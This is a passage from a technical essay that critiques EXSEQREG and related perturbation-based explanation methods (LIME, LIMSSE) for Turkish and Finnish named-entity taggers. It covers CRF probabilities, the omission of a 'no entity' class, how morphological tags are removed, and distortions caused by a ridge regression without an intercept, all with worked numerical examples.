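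"House of Cards" gets three explanations, one for each word, and none of them addresses why the three words form one title. A later step in the program merges neighbouring words that have the same label, so the final query depends on all three labels agreeing. If the tagger had labelled "of" as O, this step would have split the title, but the explanation for "House" might have been the same. To save time, the program also doesn't explain words labelled O, so when the tagger misses a title, the user gets no explanation of the mistake.

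The tagger in *xDBTagger* and the joint Turkish tagger both use a CRF, which creates a further difficulty. A CRF assigns probabilities to whole label sequences. To get a probability for one word's label, one can either add up the probabilities of all sequences that contain it or ignore the CRF and normalise the word's own label scores. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a name can only be a person or a location, and "Ali" on its own scores 2 for the start of a person and 1 for the start of a location. The other three words have a combined score of 1 for person and 4 for location. If the tagger cannot change type in the middle of a name, the totals are 3 for person and 5 for location, which gives B-LOC a probability of 0.88. The scores of "Ali" alone give it 0.27. An explanation of the lower figure would explain why "Ali" resembles a person, although the tagger labelled it as part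 of a location.

### From label sequences to entity types

Some taggers classify whole spans, so they output a type for each span directly. The model in *Instance-Based Learning of Span Representations* (2020) compares a candidate such as "Franz Kafka" with spans from the training data. It converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the training spans with that label. To explain the span's type, one can use this probability directly.

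The joint Turkish tagger has no such output, so EXSEQREG has to construct one from the scores of the individual tokens. It does this in four steps for the stadium.

1. It fixes the region, here the positions 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. It keeps only the label sequences that turn the whole region into a single entity. Of the 28,561 possible sequences for four tokens, three remain: B-LOC, I-LOC, I-LOC, E-LOC and the corresponding sequences for organisations and persons.
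3. It adds up the token scores along each of these sequences.
4. It normalises the three totals so that they sum to 1.

If $r$ is the region and $o_t(k)$ is the label that type $k$ requires at position $t$, the total for each type and its probability are

$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{t \in r} s_{t,\,o_t(k)}, \qquad p(k) = \frac{\exp(\text{score}(k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\text{score}(k'))}.$$

The method repeats the calculation after each removal, and the changes in $p(k)$ go into its regression.

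This is a clear improvement on explaining each token separately, because the four words get one explanation and must share one type. Of the four targets, however, the method explains only the type of a given span, not its boundaries. The regions seem to be the entities marked in the corpus, since Güngör and colleagues list the numbers of regions (22,364 for Turkish and 25,578 for Finnish) as dataset statistics. If so, the method explains a name that the tagger missed or cut short as if the tagger had found the whole name, and it gives no explanation for a name that the tagger predicts but the annotators did not mark.

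The published formula also leaves out the CRF's transition scores, which the tagger itself uses. In the 2020 paper, the total consists of the token scores in the region, and Güngör's thesis simply calls it the total score of the entity tag. The transition scores inside a region are the same before and after a removal, but they still affect the change in probability because the conversion from scores to probabilities is not linear. Suppose location leads organisation by 1 point, other types are negligible, and removing a tag reduces that lead to zero. The probability of location falls from 0.73 to 0.50, an effect of −0.23. If the transitions favour location by another 2 points, the lead falls from 3 to 2 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.88. The effect is now only −0.07, although the tag contributed the same amount to the token scores.

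### When the tagger drops the entity

The second step of the conversion also removes the possibility that the words are not a name at all. Güngör and colleagues first select sequences with a pattern that admits one made up only of O labels, but they then exclude it by keeping only sequences that contain a single entity. They justify this filter by saying that the trained tagger consistently gives very low probabilities to invalid sequences and to those with several entities. This reason does not cover the sequence O, O, O, O, which is valid and contains no entities, and which is the most obvious alternative when the tagger's probabilities do not clearly favour a name.

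The Finnish data are harder to interpret. They have nine entity types and a tenth class, OUTSIDE, which contains only five regions and is not explained in the paper. If OUTSIDE means "no entity", only the Finnish probabilities include that option, so scores from Finnish and Turkish would not measure the same thing.

A small example shows what can go wrong without a "no entity" class. The totals for a region are initially 5 for LOC, 2 for ORG, 1 for PER and 3 for "no entity". Removing a feature lowers each of the three entity types by 3 points and leaves the "no entity" score unchanged.

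| | LOC | ORG | PER | No entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before removal | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score after removal | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Probability before, three classes | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | – |
| Probability after, three classes | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | – |
| Probability before, four classes | 0.831 | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0.112 |
| Probability after, four classes | 0.264 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.718 |

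If a tagger chooses the label with the highest total, removing the feature changes the region's label from location to no entity. But with three classes, none of the probabilities changes, so the removal effect is zero for every type and the regression receives no evidence that the feature mattered.

The reason is that subtracting the same amount from every score divides the numerator and the denominator of $p(k)$ by the same number. Any feature that raises or lowers all types equally will have no effect. We can also see this by splitting the four-class probability of a location into two factors:

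$$P(\text{LOC}) = P(\text{entity}) \times P(\text{LOC} \mid \text{entity})$$

This product is 0.888 × 0.936 = 0.831 before the removal and 0.282 × 0.936 = 0.264 after it. Only the first factor changes, and EXSEQREG's region probability for Turkish corresponds to the second.

This affects how we interpret the proper-noun tag, Prop, which has the highest average score for all three Turkish entity types. We expect Prop mainly to mark a word as a name of some kind, and so to support the three types about equally. Equal support contributes nothing to Prop's score, but any help Prop gives in telling one type from another can contribute. In a single region the three probabilities sum to 1, so if removing Prop makes "location" less likely, it must make "organisation" or "person" more likely. Prop can still rank first for all three types because each type's average covers different regions. Güngör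 and colleagues may well be right that the tagger depends on the analyser to recognise proper nouns, but the scores don't measure that dependence.

One could check how often the tagger drops an entity in this way by running the full tagger on the altered sentences. It would also be easy to add the missing class, since the tagger already computes a score for O at every position. That would solve the problem in the table, but it would not cover changes in the boundaries, such as the reading in which "Ali" is a separate person. The filter excludes that reading because it contains two entities. Such sequences may be very unlikely in the original sentence but become much more likely once a feature is missing.

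The CRF itself offers a more complete target. We can take the set $Y_{r,k}$ of all label sequences for the sentence in which exactly the region $r$ is an entity of type $k$, and add up their probabilities:

$$P(r \text{ is } k \mid X) = \sum_{y \in Y_{r,k}} P(y \mid X)$$

The standard forward-backward algorithm computes such sums without listing the sequences. The resulting probability takes into account the transition scores, the possibility of no entity and every other way of drawing the boundaries. But a fall in this probability does not show whether the tagger has changed the type, moved a boundary or missed the name altogether.

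### Contrasts between labels

Naming the alternative makes the target more specific. For example, we can ask why the tagger chose LOC rather than ORG. A simple measure is the difference between the two labels' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the table above, LOC leads ORG by 3 points both before and after the feature is removed, so the feature makes no difference to that choice. Compared with the "no entity" label, LOC goes from 2 points ahead to 1 point behind, a change of −3. Both results are correct, because the feature helped the tagger recognise a name but did not help it choose the type.

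Differences between scores also avoid the problem with the transitions. As long as the labels outside the region stay the same, the transition scores add a fixed amount to each side, which cancels when we compare the difference before and after a removal. In the earlier example, removing the tag reduces the lead of location over organisation by 1 point, whether or not we include the transitions.

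The remedy is only partial, because someone still has to choose the alternative. A person who compared only the entity types with one another would overlook the lost name, which the three-class probabilities also fail to show. Usta and colleagues display each label against its negation, for instance "tv_series.title" against "NOT tv_series.title". This contrast covers every alternative at once, including O, but does not distinguish between them. Comparing a label with each alternative separately soon requires many comparisons. A Finnish location has nine alternatives (eight other entity types and no entity), even before we consider different boundaries.

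A practical choice is to compare the tagger's original answer with its answer after the removal. In the first example, removing the tag on "Ali" makes the tagger prefer a person followed by a three-word location. The original reading was three times as likely as this one before the removal, but only about half as likely afterwards. This comparison shows that the tag on "Ali" is evidence for where the name begins, whereas a score for the type of the four-word span would be zero.

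## What happens when a morphological feature is removed

Comparing a tagger's answers before and after removing a feature is informative only if we know how the removal changed the input. The Finnish word "Kiinassa" means "in China". Its analysis includes the tags Number=Sing and Case=Ine (inessive), and the ending "ssa" also marks the inessive case. To find out how much the case matters, an experimenter could cut out the word, hide it, delete the case tag or replace it with another. Each change gives the tagger a different input, so each tests something different.

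| Operation | What changes in the input | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | Its spelling, vector and tags disappear, and its neighbours become adjacent | Does the label depend on anything this word contributes? |
| Mask the word | A neutral symbol takes its place | What would the tagger output if it knew that some word stood here, but not which one? |
| Zero a vector | Zeros replace the numbers for the word or its analysis | What does the network compute when this vector adds nothing to its sums? |
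| Delete one tag | The tag disappears from every candidate analysis, and the spelling stays | What would the tagger output if the analyser never supplied this tag? |
| Swap a value | Case=Ela (elative, "from") replaces Case=Ine | Does it matter that the case is inessive rather than elative? |

Deleting or masking a whole word cannot isolate the effect of its grammatical case. If "Kiinassa" is the entity, deleting it also removes the text whose label we want to explain. Masking it keeps the position, but the mask symbol represents an unknown word only if the tagger was trained to use it that way.

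Replacing an analysis's vector with zeros can also bias the joint tagger's choice. The tagger picks the analysis with the largest dot product, and a vector of zeros always has a dot product of 0, so it will pick the zeroed analysis whenever all the others have negative products.

Deleting the tag from "Kiinassa" ("in China") leaves the letters "ssa" in place, so the effect measures what the tag contributes beyond the spelling. Swapping the tag keeps the analysis complete but creates a contradiction, because the letters still mean "in" while the new tag means "from". Changing the word as well, to "Kiinasta" ("from China"), avoids the contradiction and gives a natural input, but the experiment then no longer separates the effect of the tag from that of the spelling.

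These operations can give very different results for the same tagger. Suppose the probability of a location is 0.95 for the original word, 0.93 after a swap to the elative and 0.40 after deletion of the case tag. The swap shows that the tagger hardly distinguishes "in" from "from", which is reasonable, since both go well with places. The deletion seems to show that case matters a great deal, perhaps because the tagger treats any case of place or movement as a sign of a location. But 0.40 may just be its response to a noun with no case at all.

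### The Turkish tag "Almost"

EXSEQREG deletes each tag from every candidate analysis of the words in a region. In a Finnish example from Güngör and colleagues, the region is the product name "Amazon Web Services", and the method deletes Number=Sing from the analyses of all three words. In one of these analyses, "Amazon" is the genitive of "Amazo", since Finnish genitives end in "n". The method therefore also scores tags from analyses that the tagger may have rejected.

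The tagger passes only one analysis per word to the layers that label entities. A tag in that analysis can influence the label directly, while a tag in a rejected analysis can influence it only by affecting which analysis the tagger selects.

The tag Almost is a likely example of this indirect influence in the Turkish results. It appears to stand for a verb suffix meaning that something nearly happened, as in "düşeyazdı" ("nearly fell"). The tag is rare and hardly ever belongs to the correct analysis of a word, so Güngör and colleagues expected it to be unimportant. But it ranks 6th of 181 tags for organisations and 4th for locations, far above the locative. For persons it ranks 139th.

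They suggest that deleting Almost makes the analysis that contained it look more probable to the tagger, and that this in turn lowers the probability of the entity type. With invented numbers, the process could look like this for one word in a location:

| | Original input | Almost deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the correct analysis | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dot product of the wrong analysis, which contains Almost | 2.2 | 3.4 |
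| Analysis that the tagger selects | Correct | Wrong |
| Probability of a location | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The removal effect is −0.25 because deleting the tag replaced the correct analysis with a wrong one in the input to the entity layers. Those layers never received the tag itself, so the effect does not show that "Almost" is evidence for a location.

We can separate the two influences by running the tagger a third time, with the tag deleted but the original choice of analyses held fixed. Let $a$ be the analyses that the tagger selected originally, $a'$ those it selects after the deletion of tag $m$, and $x_{-m}$ the input without the tag. The removal effect is then

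$$\Delta_m = \underbrace{\bigl[p(k \mid x_{-m}, a) - p(k \mid x, a)\bigr]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\bigl[p(k \mid x_{-m}, a') - p(k \mid x_{-m}, a)\bigr]}_{\text{effect of a new selection}}.$$

If a tag occurs only in rejected analyses, its direct effect is exactly zero, because nothing else from those analyses reaches the entity layers. In the example, the whole −0.25 comes from the new selection.

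If the suggested explanation is right, the tagger did rely on Almost, because the tag's presence kept it from choosing a wrong analysis. But the usual interpretation of the score, that Almost is a sign of locations and organisations, would be wrong.

Güngör and colleagues offer their account as one possible explanation and did not test it. It would be easy to test, because the tagger's choice of analysis is available for every altered sentence. One could count how often deleting Almost changes that choice and check whether the probability falls only in those cases. The account also does not explain why the tag ranks low for persons. Perhaps few personal names have a candidate analysis with this tag, or a wrong analysis affects their tagging less. Averaging and standardising scores over the corpus could also affect the rank of such a rare tag.

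The same mixture can occur for familiar tags such as Loc. A word with only one candidate analysis leaves no other analysis to select, so computing scores separately for regions made up of such words would show how much of a tag's average effect comes from the direct route.

### Tags that a noun needs

Deleting a tag does not always leave a valid analysis. Without Prop, the analysis of "Moda'da" ("in Moda") becomes that of an ordinary common noun, a form that appears many times in the training data. Without Loc, it describes a noun with no case, which does not exist in the Turkish notation because words without a case ending are tagged Nom (nominative). Removing the locative in the grammatical sense would therefore mean replacing Loc with Nom or another case.

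The situation is similar in Finnish, where a noun normally has both case and number. If every noun in the training data has a number tag, the tagger has had no chance to learn what a noun without one means. Tags for abbreviations, foreign words and spelling mistakes are different, because most words lack them anyway. A ranking that compares the effects of deleting Prop and Loc, or Abbr=Yes and Number=Sing, therefore compares a deletion that produces a familiar kind of input with one whose result may be unfamiliar to the tagger.

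One pattern in the Finnish ranking might come from this. Number=Sing, the tag for singular, ranks last of 89 tags for six of the ten classes, including organisations, persons and locations. For three other classes it ranks first, second or third. A low rank means a negative score, which suggests that being singular counts against a name being a person or a place, even though such names are usually singular. The tagger may have learned a real contrast between types, but the ranks could look much the same if a missing number tag pushes the tagger towards certain types whatever the word is. The regression that turns removal effects into scores may also contribute.

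The tags also depend on one another, which can make deleting a single tag ineffective. In Finnish, a verb with the tag Mood=Ind (indicative) is always finite, so deleting VerbForm=Fin removes no information. A small effect then shows only that the tagger could still recognise a finite verb. In their conclusion, Güngör and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the features of a region as independent although one tag may strongly signal another. They add that the order of tags and the features of the words on either side of the name may also matter.

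### The out-of-distribution objection

Many researchers have objected that removing a feature creates out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. They disagree about why this is a problem.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete earlier argument, which is that when a model does worse on an altered input, we cannot tell whether it lacks the information or is confused by the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is unambiguous, because replacing some features changed the output. A model familiar with the altered input would be a different model, trained on different data.

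Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs may depend largely on the random numbers with which training began and on settings the designer chose. They call such explanations socially misaligned because the information conveyed is not the kind people expect.

Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Each explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output when a mask replaces the word. The mask never appeared in training, so the data did not teach the model what to output for it. Suppose two training runs both give "wonderful" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.90 and the other 0.20. The removal effect is −0.05 in the first model and −0.75 in the second, although both give the same output for the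 word itself.

One can check for the same problem in a tagger by training it several times with different random seeds and comparing the effects of deleting a tag. If the taggers agree on real sentences but disagree on nouns whose case tag has been deleted, the effect measured in any one tagger depends partly on its random seed. Güngör and colleagues computed their scores from one trained tagger for each language, so their rankings cannot show how much the seed matters.

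Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained the transformers BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, with ten random seeds each. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. All five methods removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method.

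Replacing words with the mask symbol and blocking the network's attention to them worked best. Zeroing the word vectors was up to 10 points worse than masking for BERT on film reviews, and cutting words out was up to 5 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Masking has an advantage in these models that it would not have in the joint tagger, because BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words during pretraining. The experiments also concern text classification, and a missing word is a much larger change than a missing tag. Still, they show that the measured effect of removing a feature depends on how it is removed.

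Unfamiliar inputs may push a model in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier of brain scans that changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, with the tumour still visible. They measure such a bias by comparing how often the model outputs each class before and after random removals. If $P(k)$ is the share of class $k$ on the original inputs and $Q(k)$ its share on the altered ones, the bias is

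$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_k Q(k)\log\frac{Q(k)}{P(k)},$$

which is zero if the shares stay the same. This measure suits random removals better than the deletion of one chosen tag. If a tagger really uses the inessive to recognise places, deleting Case=Ine ought to reduce the share of locations, and the formula would count that as bias.

### Models that behave differently on altered inputs

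The gap between real and altered inputs also lets people manipulate explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers for data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. The classifiers decided entirely by race or gender on real records, but not on the altered records that LIME and SHAP use. They report that neither method flagged race or gender as important.

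The demonstration shows that two models can give the same output for every real input and still receive completely different explanations, because real inputs do not determine what a model does with altered ones. This applies to taggers as well, although the experiments used tables rather than text and nobody has a comparable reason to disguise a Turkish entity tagger. In an ordinary tagger, chance in training could produce a smaller difference of the same kind.

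Removing a morphological feature shows how the tagger responds to the altered input, even if that input is unnatural. It is harder to use the effect to explain how the tagger processed the intact sentence.

### Training with missing features

One reply to the objection is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues added a second version of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5 to 50 per cent of the words. These models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered inputs than models trained normally, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Hase and colleagues do not claim that this training removes all influence of the random seed.

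Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar procedure for RoBERTa. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact and mask words in the other half, drawing a new masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each text. On 16 classification datasets they found no loss of performance on unmasked text, although training could take about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on artificial tasks. When every word was masked, ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than a rule that always outputs the most frequent class. Models trained with masking matched that rule, as expected when the input shows only the length of the text.

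They also ran a statistical test, omitted from earlier studies, that compares a model's internal vectors for masked texts with those for validation texts masked at random. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently. Passing does not prove that an input is familiar to the model, because it means only that the test found no difference. In a Guide Labs report, Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to the pretraining of a language model with eight billion parameters.

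For the joint tagger, we would delete random tags from the candidate analyses during training. The part of the network that chooses between analyses would then also learn to work with incomplete ones, which might prevent effects like the one suggested for Almost. However, this requires training a new tagger, and the procedure may change the reliance we want to measure. If Case=Ine is often missing during training, the new tagger may learn to get the same information from the letters "ssa". Removing the tag could then have little effect on the new tagger, even if the original depended heavily on it.

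### Replies that keep the original tagger

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without retraining it. They fit a linear transformation of its label scores, $R(z) = Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for an altered input matches the model's original class for the unaltered input as often as possible. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias and was often competitive with remedies that require more computation.

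The transformation receives only the label scores, so it can correct a general drift towards one class but cannot detect that a particular noun has lost its case. Studies of single tags also need care, because the transformation favours restoring the old label even when the label changed because the tagger depends on the deleted tag. The correction may therefore remove some of the real effect.

Realistic replacement seems better suited to tags, because the possible values are few. Instead of deleting the case of "Kiinassa", we try each case that could occur there and average the results, weighted by how likely each case is:

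$$p(k \mid x \text{ without case}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{rest of the input})\; p(k \mid x \text{ with case } c)$$

| Case | Weight | Probability of a location |
|---|---|---|
| Inessive ("in") | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Elative ("from") | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Illative ("into") | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Genitive ("of") | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Nominative | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The average is 0.72, so the effect of having no information about the case is −0.23. For the same invented tagger, deletion gave −0.55 and the swap to the elative gave −0.02. The table also shows that this tagger separates the three cases of place and movement from the other two, which none of these single figures shows.

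The weights are the weak point of this method because they should depend on the rest of the input, including the spelling, and "Kiinassa" can only be inessive. If we take the spelling into account, the inessive gets a weight of 1, the average is 0.95 and the effect is zero for any tagger. To obtain the −0.23 we had to ignore the spelling, which brings back the contradiction between tag and spelling. Averaging has also performed poorly for words, where many replacements are possible. In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, averaging over replacements proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. This may be partly because plausible words can introduce new and misleading evidence.

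Soft masking removes only part of a feature. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) set random entries of each word's vector to zero, in proportion to the word's attribution score. When the aim is to remove important words, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps each entry of its vector with a probability of 0.2. They used this to build variants of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two tests of attribution methods, and checked how often a method's scores did better than random ones. The rate rose from 0.39 to 0.53 for comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency. Choosing at random would give a rate of 0.5.

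They studied English text classification and left sequence labelling to future research. It is also unclear what a partly erased tag would mean. A word vector with a few entries missing may still be close to the original vector, but there is no grammatical category halfway between inessive and no case, and a tagger trained on complete tag vectors has not learned to handle partly erased ones.

Removing linked tags together addresses a different problem, which is that one tag can substitute for another. Deleting both VerbForm=Fin and Mood=Ind shows what the tagger loses when neither can replace the other. Deleting both case and number from "Kiinassa" leaves a bare noun, so the effect covers everything the tagger gains from these two tags. Güngör and colleagues propose that future work remove several features at a time, including features outside the region.

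A region with 12 tags has 66 pairs and 4,096 possible subsets, so an experimenter would have to choose which groups to remove in advance, most naturally from the grammar. Removing a group gives one number, which cannot be divided among the group's members without further assumptions. A noun without any inflection may also differ even more from the tagger's training data than a noun that lacks only its case, unless that data included incomplete analyses.

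## Importance scores estimated by regression

Regression divides a joint effect among several features by assuming that their contributions add up. The scores are the coefficients of a surrogate model, so they depend on the tagger, but also on which inputs the method tried, how it weighted them and what kind of regression it fitted. In the published form of EXSEQREG, the kind of regression alone can give a supporting tag a negative score.

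### How LIME computes a score

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. Güngör and colleagues describe it as a five-step method for explaining a text classifier.

1. It treats each distinct word of the text as a feature.
2. It picks a random set of words and deletes every occurrence of them. A row $z$ records 1 for each word it kept and 0 for each word it deleted.
3. It runs the classifier on the altered text and notes the probability of the label.
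4. After many repetitions, it gives each altered text a weight, which is larger for texts closer to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the probabilities from the rows, and it reports the coefficients as scores.

The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_z \Pi(x,z)\,\bigl(f(h(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $h(z)$ is the altered text for row $z$, $f(h(z))$ is the classifier's probability for that text, and $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ is the linear model's estimate of that probability. $\Pi$ gives the weights, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models, such as those that use many words.

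A typical weight is $\exp(-D^2/w^2)$, where $D$ is the cosine distance between the row and a row of ones, and $w$ is a setting called the kernel width. In a text of four words, deleting one word gives a distance of 0.13 and deleting three gives 0.5. With a width of 0.25, the two altered texts get weights of 0.75 and 0.02, so the second hardly counts. With a width of 1, the weights are 0.98 and 0.78, so both count about equally. The width determines what "local" means in LIME's name, so Sarpong and Commey include the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that define such a method.

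### LIMSSE and substrings

Deleting every occurrence of a word makes sense for a classifier that only counts words. But a recurrent network's output also depends on word order, and the word "Ali" may affect it differently in two places. Poerner and colleagues designed LIMSSE (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations) for such networks. It runs the network on short, unbroken pieces of the text instead of deleting scattered words.

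The method picks a length from one to six words and a starting point, both at random, and repeats this 3,000 times. Each piece becomes a row with ones for the words it contains. In the stadium sentence "Henüz Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu'nda oynamamıştı", for example, the piece "Sami Yen" becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). The scores are the weights $v$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{3000} \bigl(z_n \cdot v - o(k, Z_n)\bigr)^2,$$

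where $Z_n$ is the piece and $o(k, Z_n)$ is the network's output for label $k$, either as a raw score or as a probability. A further version needs only the predicted label. It fits a logistic regression to whether the network chose $k$, so it works for a system that reveals nothing else, but it treats a narrow decision and a confident one alike.

A sample of 3,000 pieces covers a short text better than a long one. A sentence of 20 words has 105 different pieces of up to six words, and the method will draw nearly all of them many times. A post of 500 words has 2,985, so the method will draw each about once on average and miss more than a third of them.

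The formula omits the intercept $\phi_0$ that LIME includes, which matters when the outputs are probabilities. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives each label a probability of 0.5 on every piece of a neutral text. With an intercept, the regression would set the intercept to 0.5 and every word's score to 0. Without one, the scores of the words in each piece would have to add up to 0.5, whatever its length. The best fit gives each word in a long text a score of about 0.12 for both labels, although no word favours either. The words can keep the same order by score, but a positive score no longer means that a word supports the label.

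LIMSSE also changes the original text much more than a single deletion does. A score from six-word fragments of a long post measures how the network handles fragments. For an entity tagger, many fragments would not contain the whole name. Güngör and colleagues avoid this problem by altering only the features inside a region and leaving every word in its place.

### The regression in EXSEQREG

EXSEQREG keeps LIME's linear model but changes most of its inputs. It removes one feature at a time, so a region with $n$ different morphological tags produces $n$ altered sentences. Adding the original sentence gives $n+1$ rows.

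Each row contains 1 for a tag that the method kept, −1 for a tag that it removed, and 0 for a tag that the region never had. Güngör and colleagues introduced this coding because a zero in LIME can mean either that a feature was removed or that it was never there. In their setting, however, ones and zeros would have been enough to distinguish the two cases. Each regression covers a single region, so a tag that the region lacks would have a zero in every row, while a removed tag would have a zero only in the row where it was removed.

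The regression predicts changes in probability instead of probabilities. For each entity type, the target is the effect that removing a tag has on the region's probability, and the target for the original sentence is 0. The regression omits LIME's distance weights because every altered sentence lacks exactly one tag and Güngör, in his thesis, treats them all as equally far from the original.

If $C$ is the matrix of rows and $\Delta p$ the list of changes for one entity type, the scores $e$ are

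$$e = \arg\min_e \; \lVert \Delta p - Ce \rVert^2 + \lVert e \rVert^2.$$

The second term is the ridge penalty, with strength 1. It is useful because most regions contain only a small fraction of their corpus's tags. The rows provide no information about the missing tags, and the penalty sets those tags' scores to exactly zero.

Güngör and colleagues illustrate the equation with a sentence that has two features, Non-emotional and Emotional. Removing Non-emotional raises the probability of the label "Positive" by 0.3, and removing Emotional lowers it by 0.1:

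$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ -0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e = \begin{pmatrix} -0.08 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

They interpret the result to mean that Non-emotional has a negative impact and Emotional has an opposite one. The signs are right, but the two scores are the same size even though one effect is three times as large as the other.

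### What the equation computes

Neither the article nor the thesis solves the equation in general, but we can do so in a few lines. Let $d_m$ be the removal effect of tag $m$ and $S$ the sum of the effects of all $n$ tags in the region. We write $I$ for the identity matrix, $J$ for a matrix of ones and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones. The usual solution of a ridge regression is

$$e = (C^\top C + I)^{-1} C^\top \Delta p,$$

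and for EXSEQREG's rows the two parts are

$$C^\top C + I = 5I + (n-3)J, \qquad C^\top \Delta p = S\,\mathbf{1} - 2d.$$

Inverting the first and multiplying gives the score of each tag:

$$e_m = -\frac{2}{5}\,d_m + \frac{S(2n-1)}{5(n^2-3n+5)}$$

The first term is the tag's own removal effect, with its sign reversed and its size reduced. The second is an offset that is the same for every tag in the region. Within a region, the scores therefore rank the tags in the order of their removal effects, and the regression adds nothing to that ranking. But the offset also depends on the other tags and can change the sign of a score.

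Suppose a region has three tags and only the first matters, with effects of −0.5, 0 and 0. The offset is −0.1 and the scores are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so the two tags with no effect seem to count against the label. If the effects are −0.5, −0.1 and 0, the scores are 0.08, −0.08 and −0.12. Removing the second tag lowers the probability, so that tag supports the label, but its score is negative.

The cause is the missing intercept. In the row for the original sentence, every tag is coded 1, so the linear model predicts a change equal to the sum of the scores, but the correct value is 0. In the row where tag $m$ is missing, it predicts that sum minus $2e_m$, and the correct value is $d_m$. Scores of $-d_m/2$ would fit every row exactly if they summed to zero, but they sum to $-S/2$. When most removals lower the probability, the best overall fit therefore shifts all the scores down.

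A score can also have the wrong sign. If $S$ is negative, a tag gets a positive score only if removing it lowers the probability by more than a certain multiple of the region's average effect. The multiple is 1.5 in a region with three or five tags, 1.27 with ten, and close to 1 with very many. A negative score therefore often means only that a tag supports the label less than the average tag does. For example, if three tags each have an effect of −0.2, they all support the label, but each gets a score of −0.04, which has the wrong sign.

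With two tags, the formula simplifies to $e_1 = (d_2 - d_1)/5$ and $e_2 = -e_1$, so the scores are always equal in size and opposite in sign. This is why the scores in the published example are opposite, and they would have been opposite even if both features had supported the label. For instance, effects of −0.5 and −0.1 give scores of 0.08 and −0.08.

### The effect of an intercept

Other versions of the regression behave better. For the region with effects of −0.5, 0 and 0, the scores are as follows.

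| Regression | Score of the first tag | Score of each other tag |
|---|---|---|
| Published equation: penalty, no intercept | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| No penalty, no intercept | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Penalty, plus an intercept that is not penalised | 0.175 | −0.025 |
| Intercept, no penalty | 0.25 | 0 |

Adding an intercept removes most of the distortion. The penalty causes the rest, because it keeps the first tag's score from reaching its full value and the intercept absorbs part of the effect. Without the penalty, each score is exactly $-d_m/2$, which can be calculated directly from the removal effects without a regression. The effect is halved because removing a tag changes its entry by two units, from 1 to −1.

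It is unclear whether the regression that produced the Turkish and Finnish scores included an intercept. Güngör's thesis gives the same equation as the article, without an intercept. The example with the two emotional features is consistent with that equation, because an unpenalised intercept would have given −0.11 and 0.05 instead of −0.08 and 0.08. But common ridge regression software adds an intercept by default, so the program that processed the corpora may have differed from the printed equation. The penalty leaves an offset in either case, though a smaller one with an intercept.

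### Averages over a corpus

An offset doesn't affect a ranking within one region, but Güngör and colleagues draw their main conclusions from averages over thousands of regions. The offset varies from region to region, so it doesn't cancel out.

Suppose the Finnish inessive tag, Case=Ine, has a removal effect of −0.2 in two regions with three tags each. In the first region, the other two tags have no removal effect, and the inessive gets a score of 0.04. In the second, the other two have removal effects of −0.4 and −0.3, and the inessive gets −0.10. Its average score is −0.03, which suggests that the inessive is evidence against a location, although removing it lowered the probability by 0.2 in both regions.

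Common tags with little effect suffer most. The Turkish word "Moda'da" has the tags Noun, Prop, A3sg, Pnon and Loc. If removing Prop has an effect of −0.3, removing Loc −0.1 and removing any of the others 0, the published equation gives these scores:

| Tag | Removal effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prop (proper noun) | −0.3 | 0.072 |
| Loc (locative) | −0.1 | −0.008 |
| Noun, A3sg (third person singular), Pnon (no possessive) | 0 | −0.048 |

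Tags such as Noun and A3sg occur in nearly every name, so they would receive the negative offset nearly every time. A tag scores zero in any region that lacks it, and if the average includes those zeros, a rare tag's average stays close to zero. The most common irrelevant tags would then rank at the bottom, below rare ones.

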